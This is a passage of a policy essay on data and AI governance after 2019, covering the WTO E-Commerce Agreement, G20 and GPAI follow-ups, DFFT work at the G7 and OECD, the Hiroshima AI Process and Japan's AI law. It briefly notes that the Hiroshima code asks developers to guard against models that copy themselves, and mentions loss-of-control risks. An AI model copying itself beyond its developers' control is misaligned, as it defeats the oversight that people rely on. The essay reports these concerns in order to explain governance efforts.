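The remaining supporters wanted the WTO to adopt the text as a plurilateral agreement, which applies to only some members. WTO law requires consensus for this, so a single objection is enough to block it. The supporters asked in February and December 2025 and failed both times. India and South Africa, two of the countries that had refused to sign in Osaka, were among those that objected.

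On 28 March 2026, at a WTO conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, 66 members undertook to apply the E-Commerce Agreement among themselves while still seeking to add it to the WTO's rules (WTO, *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce*, 2026). They account for about 70% of world trade, according to *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with Interim Arrangements* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026). China, Japan and the EU are among them, but the United States is not, although the first Trump administration had pressed for the talks in 2017, as Kanth pointed out in *MC14* (2026).

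Ten of the 24 countries that signed in Osaka in 2019 were missing from the group in Yaoundé: Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Thailand, Turkey, the United States and Viet Nam. Chile has since said it will join.

### What the agreement contains

The E-Commerce Agreement has no rule on the free flow of data and no ban on data localisation. Most of it makes ordinary digital trade easier. Courts in the countries that join must not reject a contract or signature merely because it is electronic, and customs offices must accept electronic forms. Governments must act against online fraud and unwanted commercial messages. These rules are useful, especially for small exporters, but they fall well short of "worldwide data governance".

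The part on trust did better. The section titled "Trust and Electronic Commerce" obliges every party to have a legal framework that protects personal data. It also encourages governments to make their privacy systems compatible, for instance by recognising one another's protections, as Japan and the EU did in 2019. But separate laws for particular industries are enough to meet the legal framework requirement, so it is much lighter than the EU's test.

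A separate exception lets a country restrict transfers of personal data abroad, provided its law also offers some generally available way to make them. EU law already works this way, so the agreement would give the shop in Lyon nothing new.

The hospital would gain little more, because nothing in the agreement requires a country to let a hospital's or a factory's anonymous data leave. The provision closest to Abe's idea of useful data without borders covers data that governments choose to publish, such as traffic counts. Governments must "endeavour" to make these data easy to find and reuse. The parties may return to unfinished subjects in later negotiations, and countries that stay out would then have less influence.

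For now, governments that want binding rules on data flows mostly make them in smaller groups. The EU's protocol with Japan is one example, and its proposed digital trade agreement with South Korea would be another. A European Parliament committee backed the South Korea agreement by 32 votes to five, according to The Brussels Times' *EU edges towards landmark digital trade pact with South Korea* (2026).

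### The lapse of the ban on digital duties

Since 1998 WTO members had promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software or films. Ministers renewed the promise about every two years, but in Yaoundé they failed to agree, and it lapsed. Digital Watch's *The WTO Joint Initiative on e-commerce* notes that it had lapsed once before, between 1999 and 2001, and that the lapse does not automatically bring in tariffs.

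Another attempt failed in Geneva in May 2026, and the United States and eighteen other members then agreed to keep the ban among themselves with no end date. The WTO's General Council, which includes all members, met again in October and still took no decision, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

The E-Commerce Agreement has its own ban on duties on transmissions between its parties' people and companies. The parties may still apply internal taxes, and they will review the ban in the fifth year. The ban was a modest provision when all WTO members had made the same promise, but it became one of the agreement's more valuable parts after that promise lapsed. Still, the WTO as a whole has fewer common rules on digital trade than it had when Abe spoke in Davos.

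### The dispute over its status

The 66 participants, or 67 in counts since June, have asked the WTO for substantial support for the agreement, which WTO members have not adopted. The WTO secretariat is to service it, and the director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, has agreed to hold the official text and receive each country's acceptance. Disputes would follow a procedure copied from the WTO's, with arbitrators hearing appeals because the WTO's own appeal body has stopped working.

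India and Pakistan challenged this in the General Council in July, and the United States and Brazil joined them. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reported that Pakistan objected to the lack of consultation with members about the use of WTO staff and institutions, not to the agreement's substance. Okonjo-Iweala answered that international law allowed her role and no WTO rule forbade it. In October the United States again denied that she had the authority, while the EU defended her, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

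Jane Kelsey, a New Zealand trade law scholar quoted in *WTO* (Kanth, 2026), fears that groups of members will stop seeking consensus if they can use the WTO's machinery without it. Her worry is reasonable, but the agreement creates no duties for countries that have not accepted it, any WTO member may join, and those outside it may observe its committee. The alternative was to let a few objectors stop 66 governments from using the rules among themselves.

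The agreement takes effect thirty days after the 45th acceptance. In June the coordinators called mid-2027 an "ambitious but feasible" date for reaching it. Many governments need their parliaments' approval before they can accept. Switzerland, for example, began a public consultation in October that runs until 28 January 2027, according to Ziegler (2026, *WTO*).

The EU's acceptance will count as 27, one for each member state. There are only about forty other participants, so the agreement cannot take effect without the EU unless several more countries join.

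## What later institutions took from the two proposals

Abe's phrase "Data Free Flow with Trust" has stayed in use on its own for longer than the AI principles his summit welcomed. The G7 and the OECD run a programme of work named after it. On AI, later institutions mostly cite the OECD AI Principles directly rather than the G20 annex copied from them.

### Later G20 summits

Saudi Arabia chaired the G20 after Japan. In July 2020 the G20's digital ministers reaffirmed the human-centred approach and the G20 AI Principles, according to Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Ministers reiterate commitment to promoting human-centred AI*. The ministers also collected examples of what governments were doing about research, infrastructure, regulation, jobs and cooperation. This was a small step beyond 2019, when the G20 had only taken note of the recommendations in these five areas. Italy's presidency kept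 both the principles and DFFT in 2021.

The next two hosts, Indonesia and India, had refused to sign Abe's data declaration in Osaka, and India had rejected the concept of DFFT outright in 2020. Yet both used the phrase when they held the chair. *The Evolution of the G20 Digital Agenda* (2026), a comparison of four presidencies by the Policy Innovation Lab at Stellenbosch University in South Africa, describes how they adapted it. In 2022 Indonesia studied model contract clauses for sending data abroad and looked for common ground between national data rules. In 2023 India reaffirmed DFFT but put more emphasis on "Data for Development", which treats data as a resource for public digital systems such as identity schemes. India also reaffirmed the AI principles and linked them to the UN's development goals. Brazil supported DFFT again in 2024, with the same qualification about respecting national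 laws that had probably made the phrase acceptable in Osaka.

South Africa moved further away from DFFT in 2025. The Policy Innovation Lab does not mention DFFT in its account of South Africa's data policy, which focused on "sovereign AI capabilities", local datasets and indigenous communities' authority over their own data. On AI, South Africa mainly contributed an "AI for Africa" initiative and a facility to help governments write technology policy. The lab drafted its comparison of G20 hosts with AI tools under its authors' supervision, and the comparison is a better guide to each host's priorities than to the exact wording of the declarations.

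The United States, which chairs the G20 in 2026, has offered the group a different set of principles. Ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, agreed on the "Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies" on 2 September, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). Under the principles, countries should fund basic research, help inventions reach the market and enable "trusted" adoption. According to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026), the principles also favour existing rules for each industry, with new regulation only where a technology raises new issues.

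This is close to the half of the 2019 annex that advises governments to invest and adapt their regulations. The other half covers what the builders and users of AI owe everyone else. It has no obvious counterpart among the six headings of the ministers' accompanying statement, which cover innovation policy, prosperity, skills, intellectual property, standards and supply chains. Data flows have no heading either. Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that, before the meeting, the White House said it would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, while Canada wanted more attention to public trust and safety.

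Nobody has withdrawn the 2019 principles, and the leaders could still mention them when they meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December (Ceballos, 2026, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*). The first Trump administration accepted the principles, but the second has spent its G20 presidency on other things.

### The Global Partnership on AI

Canada and France announced plans for an international panel on AI in December 2018, the month before Abe told the Diet that AI must serve only humans. The panel became the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which Japan and fourteen other founding members launched on 15 June 2020, while Abe was still in office. GPAI brought together experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society to work on practical projects. It had a secretariat at the OECD and expert centres in Montreal and Paris.

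The founding members of the Global Partnership on AI undertook to support human-centric AI as set out in the OECD's recommendation. This is good evidence that the partnership drew on the OECD text, but it doesn't show that it drew on the Osaka summit. France and Canada had planned the partnership before either the recommendation or the summit, and Abe's government joined their project.

Japan became more important to GPAI after Abe left office. It hosted the partnership's summit in Tokyo in November 2022, chaired it for the following year and later added a third expert centre in Tokyo. The centre's secretary general is Yuko Harayama, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. She had sat on Abe's science council when it worked on Society 5.0, so the later institutions kept some of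 the people involved in his policies even where they did not adopt the texts.

GPAI never worked especially well as an organisation. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024) attributes this to a poor structure, an unstable budget and an unclear mission. In July 2024 GPAI merged with the OECD's work on AI, keeping its name. The OECD (2024) said that the combined partnership had 44 member countries and would welcome others committed to its recommendation on AI, which thus became a condition of entry. The merger also gave the experts a more stable institution to work in, but the partnership did not include China, which the G20 had brought into the same agreement as the United States.

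### DFFT at the G7 and the OECD

The G7 took up DFFT while the Osaka Track was turning into ordinary trade talks. It produced a roadmap under Britain's presidency in 2021 and an action plan under Germany's in 2022. In April 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7's digital ministers agreed to set up an "Institutional Arrangement for Partnership", which the leaders endorsed in Hiroshima the next month. Taro Kono, one of the three ministers who chaired the April meeting, had also co-chaired the 2019 meeting at Tsukuba with two other ministers.

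Despite its title, the arrangement is mainly a programme of work at the OECD. A DFFT Expert Community of officials, companies and researchers advises on practical problems but cannot make rules. The OECD's *Data free flow with trust* traces the concept to 2019 and describes the community's task as turning the concept into "practical, evidence-based policy solutions". The G7 and the OECD both name the work after Abe's phrase, which makes it the clearest case of his influence on a later institution.

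The community's first projects covered three subjects: making countries' data rules easier for companies to find and understand, moving the personal data that accompany international payments, and privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people use data without seeing all of it. These technologies could help the hospital in Lyon that wanted a company in Nagoya to train software on its lung scans. With a method called federated learning, the company would send its model to the hospital, train it there and take back only the changes to the model, so the scans would stay in France. The changes can still reveal something about individual patients, so the hospital would need further safeguards, and privacy law might still apply.

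So far the programme has produced studies, guidance and discussion, but no legal right to send data abroad. The OECD has also tried to estimate the economic effects of restricting or opening data flows. According to the summary in The Living Library's *Economic implications of data regulation*, a complete breakdown of data flows between countries could reduce world output by 4.5%, while open systems with safeguards could raise it by 1.7%. Both scenarios are hypothetical, and hardly anyone proposes the first. The estimates support the general case for keeping data moving, but they don't show which safeguards a government should accept.

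That question is harder because "trust" still has no agreed definition. A World Economic Forum paper, described in The Living Library's *Data Free Flow with Trust*, calls DFFT an "umbrella concept" and urges leaders to work towards a shared understanding of it. The OECD's own descriptions differ: *Cross-border data flows* says data that cross a border should be "adequately protected", while *Fostering cross-border data flows with trust* says they should receive "the desired oversight and protection". An outsider can test whether protection is adequate, as the European Commission did with Japan, but the desired level depends on who is asked. For example, a government that reads its citizens' messages may want a great deal of oversight.

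In December 2022, the OECD's members adopted a declaration on when police and intelligence agencies may obtain personal data from companies. They agreed that access needs a legal basis, a legitimate aim, independent oversight and some means of redress. The declaration specifies what one part of trust requires, but only among governments that already share most of these rules.

The vagueness of "data free flow with trust" let Indonesia, India and Brazil keep the phrase in G20 texts, but it is less useful to a company facing two regulators who disagree. In *Realizing Data Free Flow with Trust*, a policy brief for the G7, Tan (2025) wrote that national approaches remained fragmented and recommended building on regional agreements because worldwide cooperation had become so difficult. This seems realistic, though it is far from the single worldwide regime that Abe proposed in Davos.

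### The Hiroshima AI Process

G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their May 2023 summit, six months after ChatGPT came out, to deal with generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Japan's prime minister at the time was Fumio Kishida, who had been Abe's foreign minister from 2012 to 2017. On 30 October the leaders published eleven guiding principles for organisations that develop advanced AI, with a code of conduct that explains how to follow them. Digital ministers endorsed a wider policy framework on 1 December, which also included principles for everyone else who uses or supplies such systems.

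The G7 leaders presented the guiding principles as building on the OECD AI Principles, so the connection with 2019 is explicit, though it again runs through the OECD. Both sets are voluntary, and both ask for respect for human rights and democratic values. But the Hiroshima code is much more specific about what a developer should do:

| | G20 AI Principles, 2019 | Hiroshima code of conduct, 2023 |
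|---|---|---|
| Addressed to | Everyone who builds or runs AI | Developers of the most advanced systems |
| Before release | Risk management in general terms | Internal and independent outside testing |
| After release | Responsibility for proper functioning | Monitoring for misuse, and sharing information about incidents |
| Dangers emphasised | Unfairness, loss of privacy, unsafe operation | Also help with weapons and cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves |
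| AI-made content | Nothing specific | Watermarks or similar labels where feasible |
| Legal force | None | None |

Suppose a company's new model is good at breaking into the software that runs power stations. Under the 2019 principles, the company should manage the risk and be accountable for the result. Under the Hiroshima code, it should also test for this ability, partly by red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system do harm. It should then reduce the danger before release, publish the model's significant limitations, watch for misuse, and share what it learns with other developers and governments. The company still decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

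In Abe's speeches, the danger always came from people. By 2023 the G7 was also asking developers to consider what AI systems might do, such as copy themselves.

#### What companies report

The G7 finished a reporting framework for the code in December 2024, under Italy's presidency, and the OECD opened it to companies on 7 February 2025. Companies fill in a public questionnaire about how they identify risks, secure their models, handle incidents, label AI-made content, organise responsibility internally, and fund safety research and public benefits. Anthropic, for instance, describes in its report how it carries out its policy on dangerous capabilities, according to the action plan that the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) agreed in Tokyo.

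*News & Updates*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, described the framework as a way of checking compliance with the code. This somewhat overstates its role, because the companies report on themselves and the OECD does not audit the answers. The reports do let outsiders compare what companies claim to do, and a false statement may embarrass a company later. Nineteen organisations filed in the first round in 2025, and only 25 had filed by 4 May 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page kept by CAIDP, a campaign group that takes part in the process. The OECD began testing a simpler second version in March 2026, partly to attract smaller firms.

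#### The Friends Group

Kishida launched a group of supporting countries, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, at the OECD in May 2024. It had 49 members then, 58 in October 2025 and 66 by March 2026, along with 38 partner organisations. Members support "the spirit" of the process and take on no duties by joining.

Thirty-four of the 66 came to the group's second meeting in Tokyo in March 2026, and nine countries sent ministers, including Indonesia, which had stayed out of the Osaka Track. The resulting action plan lists what members and companies volunteered to do: workshops on the OECD AI Principles and the reporting framework, courses run with the World Bank, and a comparison of the Hiroshima code with South-East Asia's guide to AI. The Japanese ministry, Singapore's technology regulator and a South Korean preparatory school lead one study, on how different sets of rules fit together.

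Many of these governments have few officials who work on AI, and they may find a workshop more useful than another declaration. The bigger weakness is that the code matters most for a small number of companies, mainly in the United States and China. Several of the American companies take part. China had no role in writing the code, whereas it had to approve the G20's principles.

### Japan's AI law and the plans made under it

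The Diet passed Japan's first law specifically on AI on 28 May 2025, under Kishida's successor, Shigeru Ishiba. *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case, describes it as a law "to promote, and lightly regulate, AI". The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance or advice. Companies are expected to cooperate, but the law has no monetary penalties. A headquarters led by the prime minister coordinates policy, and the cabinet must adopt a basic plan.

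Sanae Takaichi became prime minister in October 2025. As communications minister, she had chaired the 2016 Takamatsu meeting, where Japan first proposed international principles for AI. Her cabinet adopted the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) on 23 December 2025 and *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) on 14 July 2026, the only two such plans so far.

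Both plans cite the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI by date, 29 March 2019. This is the most direct documentary link between the Japanese text and a later institution. The citation comes under the heading "Promoting innovation while mitigating risks", and the government promises to "thoroughly promote innovation" to realise the principles. Both plans also aim to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". They therefore keep the human-centric wording, but mostly as a reason to use more AI, much as Abe did.

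Some of the substance has survived too. The second plan commits the government to letting people use AI while keeping responsibility for decisions, which is close to what Abe told the Diet in 2019. Officials have since had to consider how this applies when AI agents carry out whole tasks on their own. They distinguish a human "in the loop", who takes part in the task, from a human "on the loop", who designs and monitors the process while the AI does the work. The second arrangement is cheaper, but a person who watches hundreds of automated decisions an hour may be formally responsible for them without being able to check them properly.

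The 2019 council's concern about dominant countries, which the G20 left out, has also reappeared. Japan's Cabinet Office now wants to avoid "excessive dependence on any particular country or company" and calls the goal "AI Sovereignty". This clearly resembles the council's concern, but the officials do not attribute it to the Social Principles, and their reasons have more to do with security and industry than with fairness.

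#### Are the light rules enough?

The main objection to the law is that a company can ignore the government's advice and risk little beyond damage to its reputation. The law also gives someone harmed by an AI system no new right to compensation. That person must rely on older laws, much like the woman whose bank refused her loan.

Supporters can answer that those older laws, on privacy, copyright and fraud, already carry penalties. They also argue that Japan's more urgent problem is that it uses too little AI. *Japan govt adopts 1st basic plan on AI* (Tuoi Tre News, 2025) reported that Japan was behind even some smaller economies in developing the technology and that the gap was growing. Heavy penalties would not help with that. But this argument is stronger for an office assistant or a care robot than for a model that can plan a cyberattack, and the government seems to recognize this.

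Fourteen months after the law passed, Takaichi's cabinet promised to review it "proactively and continuously" because of the risks from highly capable models. In remarks on 10 July 2026, published by the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, she said the government had to be able to evaluate such models and that she would strengthen Japan's AI Safety Institute, which tests them. A draft of the first plan had already proposed doubling the institute's staff, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025). News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI* reported that a government council is meanwhile looking for rules to relax so that companies can use AI and self-driving vehicles more widely, and hopes to finish its recommendations around May 2027. These aims are compatible if the government becomes stricter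 about a few powerful models and more relaxed about everyday uses.

Takaichi has been similarly cautious abroad. On 9 November 2026 she told a meeting hosted by France that advanced AI posed new security problems, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and that countries had to cooperate on them, according to *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). But she did not sign the meeting's closing document, Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*. She wants Japan to host its own AI summit soon.
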